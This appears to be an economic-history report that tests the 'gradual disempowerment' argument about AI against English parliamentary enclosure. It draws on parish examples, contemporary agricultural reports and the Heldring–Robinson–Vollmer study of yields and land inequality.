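# English enclosure as evidence that AI could weaken people's bargaining power and political voice before wages fall

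## What enclosure was, and what gradual disempowerment claims

Enclosure replaced the scattered strips and shared use-rights of an English parish with consolidated plots, each under an owner who could exclude everyone else. It went on for centuries, but the best-recorded phase ran from about 1750 to 1830, when Parliament passed thousands of private Acts that reorganised the land parish by parish, even when some owners objected. Landowners ended up with compact farms. People who had grazed a cow or cut fuel on land they did not own mostly lost the use of it, though historians still disagree about how many people this affected and how much they lost.

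Gradual disempowerment is the argument that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions that now need humans, even without a sudden takeover by machines. Some writers on AI treat enclosure as a precedent because, in their view, ordinary people lost their independence first and the loss affected their pay only later.

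A separate literature uses "enclosure" to discuss who owns knowledge. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares scientific publications to common land and argues that AI supplies the tools to turn them into private wealth. This report instead uses enclosure as a precedent for how workers and citizens could lose leverage.

### One parish before and after

*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) includes maps of the parish of Barton-upon-Humber, a market town in Lincolnshire, before and after enclosure. The first map shows most of the farmland in three open fields, which were large unfenced fields where each farmer held scattered strips and followed common rules. West Field covered 1,490 acres, South Field 1,190 and East Field 1,890, according to the Lincolnshire Extensive Urban Survey's heritage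 study, *Barton-upon-Humber* (2022).

Each strip had an owner or tenant who sowed it and had the sole right to its crop. But holders could not farm on their own schedule, because other villagers' livestock grazed the stubble after the harvest. *Enclosing the English Commons*, a 2022 University of Oxford case study, explains that everyone therefore had to harvest at about the same time, and that a farmer who tried turnips or clover risked losing them to the neighbours' animals.

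Nobody normally ploughed the land around the fields. The Ings were meadows that ran down to the river. The parish also had pastures for cows and horses, and a marsh, which people at the time called "waste". Villagers used the Common Wold, on the highest ground at the southern tip, mainly for shared grazing. Only the land close around the houses was already privately held and fenced, under agreements from the Middle Ages.

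Barton's enclosure lasted from 1793 to 1796. Three commissioners and two surveyors divided the fields, meadow and grazing land among private owners and laid out new roads, drains and embankments. The second map shows no common land. Afterwards, the three families of Marmaduke Nelson Graburn, William Graburn, and George and Sarah Uppleby held about 63 per cent of the parish. The Upplebys owned the tithes, a right to a tenth of the farm produce, which owners commonly gave up in return for land. Another 123 people owned the rest of the parish, and 116 of them had less than 100 acres each. These figures cover only ownership after enclosure, so they don't show how much of the inequality enclosure caused.

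Barton had 1,709 inhabitants in 404 houses in 1801. Even if all 126 owners lived there, about two houses in three contained nobody who owned any of the new plots. Many of those households probably belonged to tradesmen, since the town had butchers, glovers, shoemakers and rope-makers as well as farm workers. But none of these households had any further claim to whatever use they had made of the marsh and the wold.

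Barton is tidier than most cases. Heldring and colleagues think Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire is more typical of parishes in this period. A map of 1838 shows three large farms there whose owners had gradually fenced land while the fields around them stayed open. One of them, Manor Farm, was 72 per cent enclosed, and the rest was open-field strips or claims on the commons.

### Common rights, by law and by custom

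A common right was a right to use land that one did not exclusively own. The most familiar was the right to graze animals on the common pasture throughout the season and on the open fields after harvest. Villagers could also use meadow and woodland. Estover was the right to cut bracken and furze (gorse), and turbary was the right to cut turf for burning. Fuel was among a poor household's largest expenses. Some people could also dig stone, clay and sand for building.

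According to the University of Oxford case study, a person often had to own land locally to exercise a common right, and what landless people could do on common land ranged from everything to nothing, depending on the county and the century. This is more accurate than the study's brief description of common land as land that anybody could use. Villages also set limits, known as stints, on how many animals each household could put out to graze.

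Some people therefore used the pasture by legal right, which usually came with a holding or a particular cottage, while others used it only by custom. A landless family that could get hold of a calf might raise it on the common and trade the milk, as long as nobody stopped them. Grasby Parish Council's *Parliamentary Enclosures in Grasby Parish*, a local history from Lincolnshire, describes squatters who built a cottage on the waste, kept a few geese or sheep and perhaps a cow, and began to cultivate the ground. Long use sometimes became a legal right. The word "commoner" covers everyone who used common land, with or without a legal right.

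The difference between a legal right and customary use might hardly show while the common lasted, but at enclosure it decided who got what. A person who could prove a legal right could ask for a plot in exchange, although the historian Michael Turner found that many such plots were scarcely bigger than a garden and came with a share of the fencing bill. Turner (1986), in *Parliamentary Enclosures*, adds that many of these claimants sold up at once or soon after and came to depend entirely on wages. The landless, who could claim only custom, generally got nothing. One of the main disputes about enclosure is how many farm labourers had a legal right, how many used the common by custom and how many had neither, and much of the comparison with AI depends on the answer.

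### Three routes to enclosure

The most informal route was piecemeal enclosure, in which a farmer withdrew some strips from the open field and fenced them, often after swapping with neighbours to bring the strips together. Everyone else then had less stubble to graze. Lawyers never settled whether this was allowed. Some saw the common field as a permanent arrangement that bound all its members, while others saw it as a voluntary agreement that any of them could leave.

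A whole parish could also enclose by agreement if every landowner consented. This was easier with fewer landowners, and easiest under "unity of possession", when one person had acquired all the land and no one else had any rights over it. Where many people owned land, one refusal was enough to stop enclosure. Robinson, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute in California, explains that refusals were common because some rights in the commons had a firmer legal basis than others, so people with weaker rights could see beforehand that they would lose. Even small landowners had a veto, but squatters and landless labourers did not.

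The third route, parliamentary enclosure, removed the veto. Owners who wanted to enclose hired a lawyer to draft a Bill, held a public meeting, fixed a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays and petitioned Parliament. They attached a list of the parish's landowners showing who was for, against or neutral. Consent from the owners of roughly three-quarters of the land by value was usually enough. A committee of MPs checked the Bill against a long set of procedural rules, and about one Bill in five failed.

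If the Bill passed, the commissioners it named, usually three, went to the parish and heard claims while a surveyor mapped the land. Their final decision, the Award, fixed who owned what. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the commissioners first met in June 1782 and made the Award in August 1785.

The owners paid for all of this. Older estimates put the cost at £2 or £3 an acre, but Turner says it could reach £12 once fencing is included. Heldring and colleagues, drawing on Turner's other work, treat £12 as a low estimate of the average. At that price, a farmer with 20 acres owed £240 at the time of enclosure, nearly five years' income from a farm of that size.

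Older methods of enclosure continued alongside Acts of Parliament. In Turner's account, private agreements were minor compared with Acts after 1750. But a later study of local records in four southern counties, cited by Heldring and colleagues, found that agreements outside Parliament were as common as Acts during the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Such agreements often went unrecorded, so any history that relies on the Acts will miss some enclosure.

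### Dates and scale

Parliament passed the first enclosure Act in 1604, for Radipole in Dorset, but Acts stayed rare until the mid-eighteenth century, so accounts differ on when parliamentary enclosure began. Robinson's Hoover Institution essay dates its start to 1750. The NBER, an American economics institute, published a summary of the same research, *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, which gives a date of around 1700.

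Heldring and colleagues count 5,383 Acts in England, which had about 15,000 parishes. Dividing one number by the other doesn't give the share of parishes enclosed, because an Act might cover one parish, part of one, or a field that several shared. Parliament enacted over 5,200 Bills between 1604 and 1914, covering some 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England, according to its own figures as quoted in a local history from Alvingham Village in Lincolnshire. The Oxford case study counts about 4,000 Acts between 1760 and 1870 and puts the area at a sixth. The different periods explain at least part of the gap.

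By any of these figures, Parliament enclosed less than half of the country. Turner reports estimates by the historian J. R. Wordie for enclosure of every kind.

| Period | Share of England's area enclosed |
|---|---|
| Before 1500 | about 45% |
| 1500–1599 | about 2% |
| 1600–1699 | about 24% |
| 1700–1799 | about 13% |
| 1800–1914 | about 11.4% |
| Still common land in 1914 | about 4.6% |

The seventeenth-century figure is the least reliable. Wordie could account for about three-quarters of England from other evidence and assigned the remaining quarter to the century with the thinnest records. Turner suspects that the unrecorded enclosure was spread over a much longer period.

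Turner also warns against reading the smaller percentages for later centuries as a sign that little happened. Parliament enclosed 18 per cent of England in two bursts of about twenty years each, the first in the 1760s and 1770s and the second during the wars with France from 1793 to 1815. Acts covered more than half of Oxfordshire, Northamptonshire and Cambridgeshire in under a century, but almost none of the land in the south-east, the south-west and along the Welsh border. Much of the heavy Midland soil enclosed in the first burst went from crops to grass, which takes fewer workers, whereas wartime enclosers wanted more grain. Enclosure therefore affected a labourer in Northamptonshire in 1770 differently from one in Devon in 1810, and a national average of wages will hide the difference.

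### The argument about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though nothing in the nature of these institutions makes them do so. Two kinds of influence keep them roughly aligned with what people want. People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from institutions' need for human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them healthy, educated and more or less willing, whether or not its constitution requires it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underestimate implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

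"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI would weaken people's influence as both workers and customers. According to the paper, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. People can steer production as customers largely because they earn wages as workers. If AI systems did the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and their spending would shape less of what gets made. Strikes would also lose their force because employers would have a substitute for the strikers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move into others. The paper's argument depends on AI competing with people across nearly the whole range of mental work.

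The same reasoning applies to the state, which needs its citizens less once it can tax AI profits and automate its police and army. The paper's main historical parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. The argument also extends to culture. Ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out with them, and that check would weaken if AI systems could sustain ideas on their own.

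All of this can happen without any machine seeking power. Firms and governments that keep relying on people lose ground to rivals that replace them with AI, so each has a reason to do the same. The three systems also don't reliably correct one another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it solves poverty but leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

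Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even get richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks, and economic growth can hide the shift. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) restates the milder outcome, in which people are numerous and prosperous but lack meaningful influence, and calls it an existential catastrophe only if they have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining that influence.

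Whether relative disempowerment is bad is debatable. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's (2025) forum post of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy did so during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. This reply has some force against the idea that a smaller share of power is in itself a harm, but less against the worry that enclosure bears on, which is that people without leverage cannot defend the living standards they still have.

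The paper's one chart shows wages in a simplified future in which AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. They rise because machines make everything else more plentiful while workers are still scarce, so the tasks that only people can do pay better. Once few such tasks remain, workers have to compete with machines on cost.

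That path assumes that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which AI eventually passes. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, traces the chart to a model that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. In another version of the model there is no maximum, some work is always beyond machines, and labour keeps its share of income. Nottingham is drawn to this second version but doubts that it offers much safety, because high wages are themselves a reason to automate whatever people still do. Neither version models political influence. The chart illustrates how pay could look healthy shortly before it collapses, but the paper supports its claim that people lose power in the meantime only with a prose argument.

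### Where enclosure comes in

The main text of *Gradual Disempowerment* never mentions enclosure. Its closest example, borrowed from another writer, is England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong start. Kulveit and colleagues use that case to show that owning capital may not protect people when an economy changes quickly. In the enclosure story, by contrast, large landowners are the winners. They also call for historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions, and the comparison with enclosure is one attempt to provide it.

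For the comparison to work as a warning, events in England should have come in a particular order:

1. Property changed. Enclosure ended common rights and customary uses.
2. Bargaining power fell. Households with no cow or free fuel had less to live on if they turned down an employer's terms, and so found it harder to hold out for better ones.
3. Political voice weakened. People who depended on an employer or on parish relief had less ability to influence public decisions by vote, petition, protest or the threat of disorder.
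4. Wages suffered only afterwards, if at all.

Kulveit and colleagues expect economic, political and cultural losses to reinforce one another, but they do not say which must come first. The claim that bargaining power and political voice would weaken before wages fall is therefore more specific than theirs. Enclosure also began differently. It took away land, but a farmer in 1800 still had to hire somebody to bring in the harvest, whereas AI would take away the need for labour.

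The order can also fail at any point. If few labourers had used the commons, the second step would have affected few of them. If farm pay dropped as soon as the land was enclosed, there was no period in which wages held up while labourers lost power. And if labourers had almost no political voice in 1750, enclosure could not have taken much of it. England is useful because each Act and Award has a date, so historians can check how wages, poor relief and riots in a parish changed around the year its commons disappeared.

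## The case that enclosure shows power being lost before pay

Historians who see enclosure as a loss of power start with how labouring families lived before it. In *The Village Labourer, 1760-1832* (1911), J. L. and Barbara Hammond describe how "a labourer with land" became "a labourer without land". Before enclosure, the labourer worked for wages but did not live on them alone. He took fuel from the waste, kept a cow or a pig on the common pasture and perhaps grew a small crop on a strip in the open fields, while his wife and children earned money by working at home. Enclosure took away the strip, the pasture and the fuel, and industrialisation took away the family's home earnings in the same period, leaving the household with little more than the man's wage.

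Wage figures alone would not show this change. If a farmer paid the same weekly wage before and after enclosure, the labourer would still lose the value of the milk and fuel. He would also need the wage more, and the farmer would know it. The claim that power was lost before pay therefore holds only if "pay" means the money wage, because the household's total income fell as soon as the family sold the cow.

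The Hammonds take the example of Merton parish from a history of Oxfordshire. Around the middle of the eighteenth century, an enclosure Act cancelled every lease there, and about twenty-five farms became five or six. The small farmers turned into labourers, and within a few years they needed poor relief, which was funded by a local tax. The remaining farmers, who paid much of that tax, cut the relief as low as they could, stopped taking on servants and had cottages pulled down so that fewer poor people could live in the parish. The families who had lost their farms had no means of resisting. But most of them had been tenant farmers rather than labourers with a cow, and hardship reached them quickly, so Merton had no long period in which living standards held up while people lost power.

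### Marx on compulsion, Thompson on autonomy

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx treated enclosure as part of a process that began in the late fifteenth century and separated country people from the land over some three hundred years. Landlords drove out tenants to make room for sheep, the Crown gave away church estates, and in the eighteenth century Parliament made the taking of land legal. Marx described enclosure Acts as decrees by which landlords gave themselves the people's land. He wrote that they helped, along with the growth of large farms, to "set free" the rural population for manufacturing. His quotation marks are ironic, because these people became free to take any job by losing their other ways of living.

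Marx's dates are unreliable. He wrote that the last trace of the labourer's common land had disappeared by the end of the eighteenth century, but he also counted 3.5 million acres of common that landlords took between 1801 and 1831. The eighteenth-century writers he quotes are more useful. Richard Price, a critic of large farms, predicted that small farmers who lost their land would have to work for others and buy everything they needed. There might be more labour, he wrote, "because there will be more compulsion to it". An opponent who defended enclosure replied that if men who had to work for others produced more, the nation should welcome it. Both writers expected people to do more work for employers once they could no longer support themselves, though they disagreed about whether this was good.

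E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), called enclosure a "case of class robbery" and argued that income was too narrow a measure of what working people lost in these decades. He thought people could consume more on average and still become less free. A wage series doesn't record whether a man can stop work to tend his own animals, or whether he dares to argue with the farmer who employs him.

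Slater (1907), in *The English Peasantry and the Enclosure of Common Fields*, describes another such loss. In an open-field village, no clear line divided cottagers who worked mostly for others from those who worked mostly for themselves, and a capable labourer could become a farmer by taking on a few strips of land at a time. After enclosure, farms were larger and took more capital to run, so a labourer had almost no chance of getting one. This closed off a way out of wage labour, even for people whose wages had not changed.

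None of these historians claims that farm wages stayed healthy while labourers lost their independence. Marx cites Sir Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in the 1790s, as evidence that wages fell below subsistence between 1765 and 1780 and that parishes had to top them up. The Hammonds and Thompson describe farm labourers as desperately poor, and argue that enclosure made people dependent and that poverty came with the dependence. Anyone who uses enclosure to warn that AI could weaken people's power before it lowers their wages is adding the claim about timing, and needs separate evidence for it.

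### What the advocates of enclosure wrote

Some of the best evidence that commons gave labourers independence comes from people who wanted the commons enclosed. The Board of Agriculture commissioned reports on the English counties, and the Hammonds collected passages from them. In the report on Shropshire, *General view of the agriculture of the county of Salop* (1794), Bishton wrote that the use of common land "operates upon the mind as a sort of independence". He expected that once the commons were gone, labourers would work every day of the year and send their children out to work early. He also thought enclosure would secure the "subordination of the lower ranks of society", which he believed the country badly needed.

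John Billingsley, who reported on Somerset, complained that a man with a cow or two, a hog and a few geese thought himself better than his neighbours. Billingsley wrote that the man lost quarter-days, half-days and sometimes whole days to looking after his animals, and came to find day labour "disgusting". Middleton, who reported on Middlesex, objected that free fuel and grazing made poor people want to live with as little labour as possible. A farmer named Arbuthnot had likewise complained in a 1773 pamphlet that commoners who were offered work would say they had to look for their sheep or get their cow out of the pound.

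Arbuthnot also called the benefit of commons to the poor "merely nominal", and Billingsley called it imaginary. This seems to contradict their complaint, since a worthless common could hardly help anyone refuse work. Figures from the time suggest how both claims could seem true to an employer. The Earl of Winchilsea, a landowner in Rutland, reported in 1796 that labourers who managed well cleared about 20 pence a week from each cow. Slater gives a day labourer's wage in Herefordshire in the 1790s as six shillings a week in summer and five in winter, plus cider. That is a shilling a day or slightly less, so a cow brought in about as much as two days' work. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different counties and Winchilsea's labourers rented their land from him. But it fits the complaints, since income from a cow was too small to replace a job but could cover the occasional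 day off that annoyed Billingsley.

Winchilsea wrote approvingly that keeping a cow gave labourers "a sort of independence", the same words Bishton had used as a criticism, and made them value their good character more. He also explained why so many Midland labourers had lost their cow pastures. Farmers disliked seeing labourers rent land, partly because they wanted it themselves and partly, he feared, because they wanted labourers to be "more dependent upon them". So they offered to rent the cottage and its land together, kept the land and let the bare cottage back to the labourer. Landlords' agents often agreed because it was easier to collect rent from six tenants than from sixty. Some labourers therefore lost their land through ordinary lettings, without any enclosure Act.

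In Marx's time, according to a Dr Hunter whom Marx quotes, farmers and landlords still worked "hand in hand" to keep land away from cottages because a few acres "would make the labourers too independent".

These statements are stronger evidence about bargaining power than complaints from commoners and their sympathisers. In 1797, cottagers and small owners at Raunds in Northamptonshire petitioned Parliament against a Bill to enclose their parish. They said their cows kept their families through the winter, when they could not buy milk from other farmers at any price. They may well have been right, but they had good reason to stress what they would lose, whereas Bishton and Billingsley had no reason to make commons sound useful to the poor. Promising that enclosure would make labourers work harder would have made little sense if grazing rights had no effect on whether people took work. Employers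 were also best placed to notice when people turned work down.

This evidence has limits. Reports to the Board were partly meant to persuade landowners, who might be more willing to pay for an enclosure if they expected it to make labourers obedient. Employers in many periods have called their workers lazy. Bishton was predicting what enclosure would do, not reporting what had happened in a parish that had lost its commons. The Hammonds picked these passages to make a case against the landlords. The quotations do show that some employers saw commons as a source of independence and wanted it reduced. Historians such as Jeanette Neeson, Jane Humphries and Leigh Shaw-Taylor disagree about how many labourers had any such independence.

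### Arthur Young's change of mind

Arthur Young, the best-known farming writer of the period, had promoted enclosure for decades and had once called the benefit of commons to the poor "perfectly contemptible". While travelling in 1800, when food was scarce and expensive, he noticed that cottagers who had kept a little land were determined not to ask for poor relief. This led him to look again at what enclosure had done elsewhere. He concluded in *An inquiry into the propriety of applying wastes to the better maintenance* (1801) that nineteen enclosure Bills out of twenty injured the poor. He wrote that a poor man in one of these parishes could truthfully say, "I had a cow and an Act of Parliament has taken it from me."

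Young's own figures show injury to labourers in about two-thirds of parishes rather than nineteen-twentieths. He had full details for thirty-seven enclosed parishes and found twelve where labourers had not been injured, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history. The Board of Agriculture's 1808 general report on enclosures covered sixty-eight Acts, mostly in the eastern counties. Its witnesses, clergymen and others whom the Board considered impartial, reported harm to the poor in fifty-three cases. At Alconbury in Huntingdonshire, for example, several families had to give up their cows, and their neighbours could no longer buy a halfpenny's worth of milk.

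Slater gives these findings extra weight because they came mainly from people who still wanted more enclosure, and he is right that these people had no motive to invent the harm. But the witnesses mostly described the loss of cows, milk and fuel. The cases Slater quotes don't show whether labourers then accepted worse terms from farmers, so they are better evidence of lost livelihoods than of lost bargaining power.

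Young cared more about the cost of poor relief than about bargaining. He proposed that the country spend £20 million on cottages and land for half a million families, but any family that asked for relief would lose its holding. The Board allowed him to print the scheme only if he made clear it was not official. Slater thinks no more than one in a hundred enclosure Acts before 1845 made special provision for the poor.

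### Enclosure in arguments about AI

Most comparisons between AI and enclosure are about data. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) summarises Kasy's 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, whose title adapts Marx's "means of production". Kasy, an economist, defines AI systems as systems that maximise a measurable objective, such as clicks on an advertisement. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that go into a system also chooses its objective. Kasy therefore thinks the main conflicts over AI are between groups of people who want different things, and that the idea of a conflict between humans and machines hides this.

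In the book, Kasy compares AI companies with landowners who turned common land into private property. The companies have gathered creative work, personal information and records of people's online lives, and they control the models they train on them. Kasy thinks that giving each person ownership of their own data would not solve the problem, because a model learns from patterns across millions of people and can predict what someone will do even if that person has never shared anything. One person's refusal to hand over data therefore has almost no effect, and Kasy wants the people AI affects to control its objectives together, by democratic means.

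Williams addresses an obvious difficulty with this comparison. Copying a scientific paper does not use it up, as one family's cow uses up the grass it eats. Williams replies that AI companies hope to earn trillions of dollars from other people's writing while giving back very little. A flood of poor AI-generated work also damages the social system that maintains the scientific literature, which relies on peer review to decide what belongs in it. Williams counts scientists as commoners because their way of life depends on a shared resource and lies partly outside the market. This resembles Thompson's concern with autonomy, although Williams deliberately avoids predicting what AI will be able to do or how it will change society.

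Nwachukwu (2026), in *We are in a digital version of the enclosures*, argues that enclosure freed lords from their old obligations to commoners but left them in control of the land. Nwachukwu sees the same pattern in Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme and have users moderate one another, while the company keeps control of the platform. Users have lost some of their voice in the rules, but we can infer little from this about their position as workers.

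Vipra (2025), in *AI automation is enclosure*, comes closest to addressing bargaining power. Vipra assumes for the sake of argument that AI companies' claims about their products are true. If AI can do most intellectual work more cheaply than people can, it encloses people's ability to earn a living from their minds. Vipra treats that ability as a kind of commons because societies produce and govern it together. Marx's dispossessed villagers could still sell their labour to factories. In Vipra's scenario workers can no longer do even that, so they become paupers rather than a working class.

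Vipra takes the remedy from Thomas Paine. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine argued that landowners owed everyone else a ground rent, because the earth had been common property before people cultivated it. Vipra proposes a tax on data to pay for a universal basic income, which people would receive as a right. Since data moves easily across borders, the government might tax data centres instead.

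### Taking knowledge and taking away the power to refuse

Vipra's proposal combines two arguments that need separating, because either could be true without the other. The first is that AI companies have taken shared knowledge without asking or paying for it. The second is that AI takes away workers' ability to refuse bad terms, because an employer can use a machine instead.

Suppose an AI company paid every author whose work it used, at a price they all accepted. If the resulting system could do an accountant's job for a fraction of the salary, accountants would still struggle to hold out for better pay. Now suppose a company copied everything without paying, but its product only helped accountants work faster and employers needed as many of them as before. The authors would have a grievance, but the accountants could still threaten to leave.

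Gradual disempowerment concerns whether firms and governments still need people's work, so the argument depends on what happens to the accountants, not on whether the companies obtained their training data fairly.

The argument about shared knowledge does help explain who would gain the power that workers lose. If a few companies own the systems that replace workers, much of the workers' leverage passes to those companies and to the employers who rent their products. Control over AI could also weaken workers without replacing any of them. Kasy gives the example of employers using AI to screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. The advertised wage need not change, but the people hired are less likely to bargain together.

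Shared knowledge also gives people a claim to payment, and payment could restore some of their ability to refuse work. If Vipra's data rent covered a worker's basic needs, the worker could turn down a bad job much as a labourer with a cow could turn down a day's work in Somerset. But a family looked after its own cow, whereas a government would have to keep paying the basic income. The commoners' position was not secure either, since Parliament enclosed Raunds in 1797 despite the petition.

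## The case that enclosure was growth with losers

Arthur Young concluded in 1801 that most enclosure Bills had injured the poor, but he went on arguing that enclosure improved farming. In 1808 he compared two Cambridgeshire parishes separated only by a hedgerow. Childersley was enclosed, while Hardwicke still had its common fields. Young judged the soil "perfectly similar", yet wheat yields in Childersley were 50 per cent higher, as Heldring and colleagues recount.

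Both of Young's conclusions could be true, since an Act might give a parish a bigger harvest and still leave a labourer without his cow. England's growing population needed more food, and farmers in open fields could not easily try new crops without their neighbours' agreement. On the growth view, enclosure fed more people and helped to create work, first on farms and then in industry. People who lost their grazing or had to sell a small farm were worse off, but the loss happened only once, and they and their children could then earn a living in a richer economy. If this is right, enclosure caused hardship without a lasting loss of power, and it gives little support to the argument about gradual disempowerment.

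One pair of parishes can't prove much of this. Childersley may have had better farmers or richer landlords, and Young was looking for examples that favoured enclosure. Later researchers have studied whether labourers stayed in enclosed villages, how much output rose across the country, and who received the gains.

### Did enclosure drive labourers out?

In 1946 the economist Maurice Dobb restated Marx's idea that enclosure pushed country people into the factories. Chambers (1953), in *Enclosure and Labour Supply in the Industrial Revolution*, argued that population growth was a more important source of wage labourers. If the number of families in a village grows by half and the land stays the same, more of them will have to work for wages whether or not anyone encloses the fields. Snell (2012) quotes Chambers's view that the sources of this growth "were not the direct or indirect product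 of compulsion", and adds that later historians often stated the argument more strongly than Chambers had.

After Chambers, the orthodox view was that enclosure caused no real flight from the countryside. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey likewise wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Enclosure Revision* (2025), that workers driven off the land by enclosure made up a tiny part of the industrial workforce.

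*Parliamentary Enclosure and Uprooted Labor*, an article on a libertarian website, argues that Chambers's evidence on the population of enclosed villages was inadequate. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, using the 1841 census, did find a small county-level link between parliamentary enclosure and people leaving.

Even if Chambers was right that population growth explains why so many people came to need wages, the growth case also has to show that those people could still turn down a bad employer. A village's population can grow while its labourers lose bargaining power, because more people are competing for the same jobs and some of them stay only because they have nowhere better to go.

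### Measuring the harvest across England

The largest study of enclosure's economic effects is by Heldring and colleagues, whose latest version dates from May 2024. They took wheat yields from surveys that officials made after 1836, when Parliament replaced tithes in kind with money payments. The surveys give yields for 3,641 rural parishes in the sample, of which 1,163 had enclosed by Act between 1750 and 1830. The same records give the value of more than eight million plots, which the study uses to measure inequality in landholding.

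A simple comparison finds yields only about 3 per cent higher in parishes with enclosure Acts. But many of the other parishes, like Elmstone Hardwicke, were already partly fenced and had probably gained some of the benefit of enclosure, so this partly compares enclosed land with other enclosed land. Parishes also chose whether to petition, and those with the least to gain were the least likely to do so.

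To get round this, Heldring and colleagues looked for something that made a parish more likely to get an Act but had no other connection with its farming. They used the behaviour of the MPs on the committees that checked enclosure Bills. Each committee usually consisted of members from the same county and nearby constituencies, and some committees probably applied the rules more strictly than others. For every parish, the researchers calculated what share of the enclosure petitions from the 350 nearest parishes had succeeded, leaving out the parish itself so that its own prospects could not affect the figure.

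Meldreth in Cambridgeshire is an example. Its 350 neighbours include parishes in Bedfordshire and Hertfordshire, whose MPs might plausibly have judged a Bill from Meldreth. When Meldreth did petition in 1812, both of Cambridgeshire's MPs joined the committee, and an MP for Hertfordshire later reported that the Bill complied with the rules. The success rate among neighbours can also be calculated for parishes that never petitioned and so never had a committee.

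This success rate is an instrumental variable, meaning that it predicts enclosure but should affect harvests only through enclosure. In the wheat sample, a parish whose neighbours always succeeded was 58 percentage points more likely to enclose by Act than one whose neighbours always failed. Using only the differences in enclosure that the success rate predicts, the study finds that an Act raised wheat yields by 45 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 82 per cent.

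Enclosure also made landholding more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount of land and 100 when one person has it all, rose by 22 points. This is a very large effect, given that the average parish in the sample had a Gini of 74.

Heldring and colleagues also found that enclosed parishes grew more turnips, had fewer bad roads, and more often used a four-crop rotation that kept the soil fertile without leaving land unplanted. Their residents registered more agricultural patents. Supporters of enclosure had expected changes like these.

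### How far to trust the 45 per cent

The calculation depends on the neighbours' success rate being linked to farming only through enclosure. Heldring and colleagues show that the rate was unrelated to a parish's taxable wealth in 1525, its suitability for wheat, or the share of better-off farmers living there around 1700. They also repeated the calculation without the closest parishes, in case these shared markets or farming habits with the parish being studied. The effect on yields remained until they removed about the 100 nearest parishes, then fell to zero. This could be because more distant parishes had different MPs and so were a poor guide to the committee, or because conditions shared by nearby parishes explain some of the result.

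In *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer (HRV)*, Summerhill raised both this question and a related one about precision. Neighbouring parishes tend to resemble one another, so the 3,641 parishes provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. Heldring and colleagues adjust for this by treating parishes within 70 kilometres of each other as related, but Summerhill asks whether their adjustment still makes the estimates look too certain.

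The records are also incomplete, because the officials of the 1830s usually had no reason to record yields where an enclosure Act had already replaced the tithe with land. Most of the missing parishes are in the Midlands, where parliamentary enclosure was especially common. Leaving out the worst-covered counties makes little difference to the result, which is reassuring about the rest of England, but we still don't know what happened in the missing parishes.

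Even if the method works, the instrumental variable estimate of 45 per cent is the gain for parishes whose decision on enclosure depended on their chances in Parliament, not for the average parish. These parishes still had enough open land for an Act to be worth considering. A parish that had already fenced most of its fields would not have petitioned however friendly the committee was, so it gets little weight in the estimate.

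To estimate an average for all parishes, the researchers calculated how the gain varied with a parish's reluctance to enclose by Act. Predicted yields after an Act were about the same everywhere, but yields without one were much higher in the reluctant parishes, probably because piecemeal enclosure had already improved their farming. An Act therefore added less there. For the most reluctant parishes, the researchers had to extend the pattern beyond the range where they could properly compare enclosed and unenclosed parishes.

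The paper's introduction puts the average effect 75 to 78 per cent below the headline estimate. Its appendix instead defines these percentages as shares of the gap between the simple comparison and the headline estimate, with 75 per cent for yields and 78 per cent for inequality. The last column below covers both readings.

| Effect of an enclosure Act | Simple comparison | Parishes whose choice depended on Parliament | Estimated average for all parishes |
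|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat yield | about 3% higher | 45% higher | roughly 11–14% higher |
| Land-value Gini | 3–4 points higher | 22 points higher | roughly 5–8 points higher |

An average gain of 11 to 14 per cent is still worth having in a country with more people to feed, but it is much less than Young's 50 per cent. Anyone who uses the larger figure for the benefits of enclosure should also use the larger figure for inequality.

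### Higher rents and who received them

Heldring and colleagues also studied rents on land owned by charities, where they could follow the same plots over time and compare those that were enclosed with those that were not. Rents on the two groups had moved similarly before enclosure. In the decade of enclosure, the rent of an enclosed plot rose by about a quarter of a pound per acre relative to the others, or 25 per cent of the average rent. The gap lasted about three more decades.

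This method doesn't depend on MPs or neighbouring parishes, so it is a useful check. But it covers only charity land, and a higher rent could mean either that the land produced more, so the tenant could pay more, or that the landlord took a larger share of what the tenant was already producing.

Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, tried to separate these explanations with figures that Young had collected on his tours of England in the late 1760s. The figures covered 231 farms, of which 159 were enclosed, 27 open and 45 partly open. For each farm, Allen estimated what it earned after paying for labour, seed, animals and equipment. He then subtracted rent, tithes and taxes to see what remained for the farmer.

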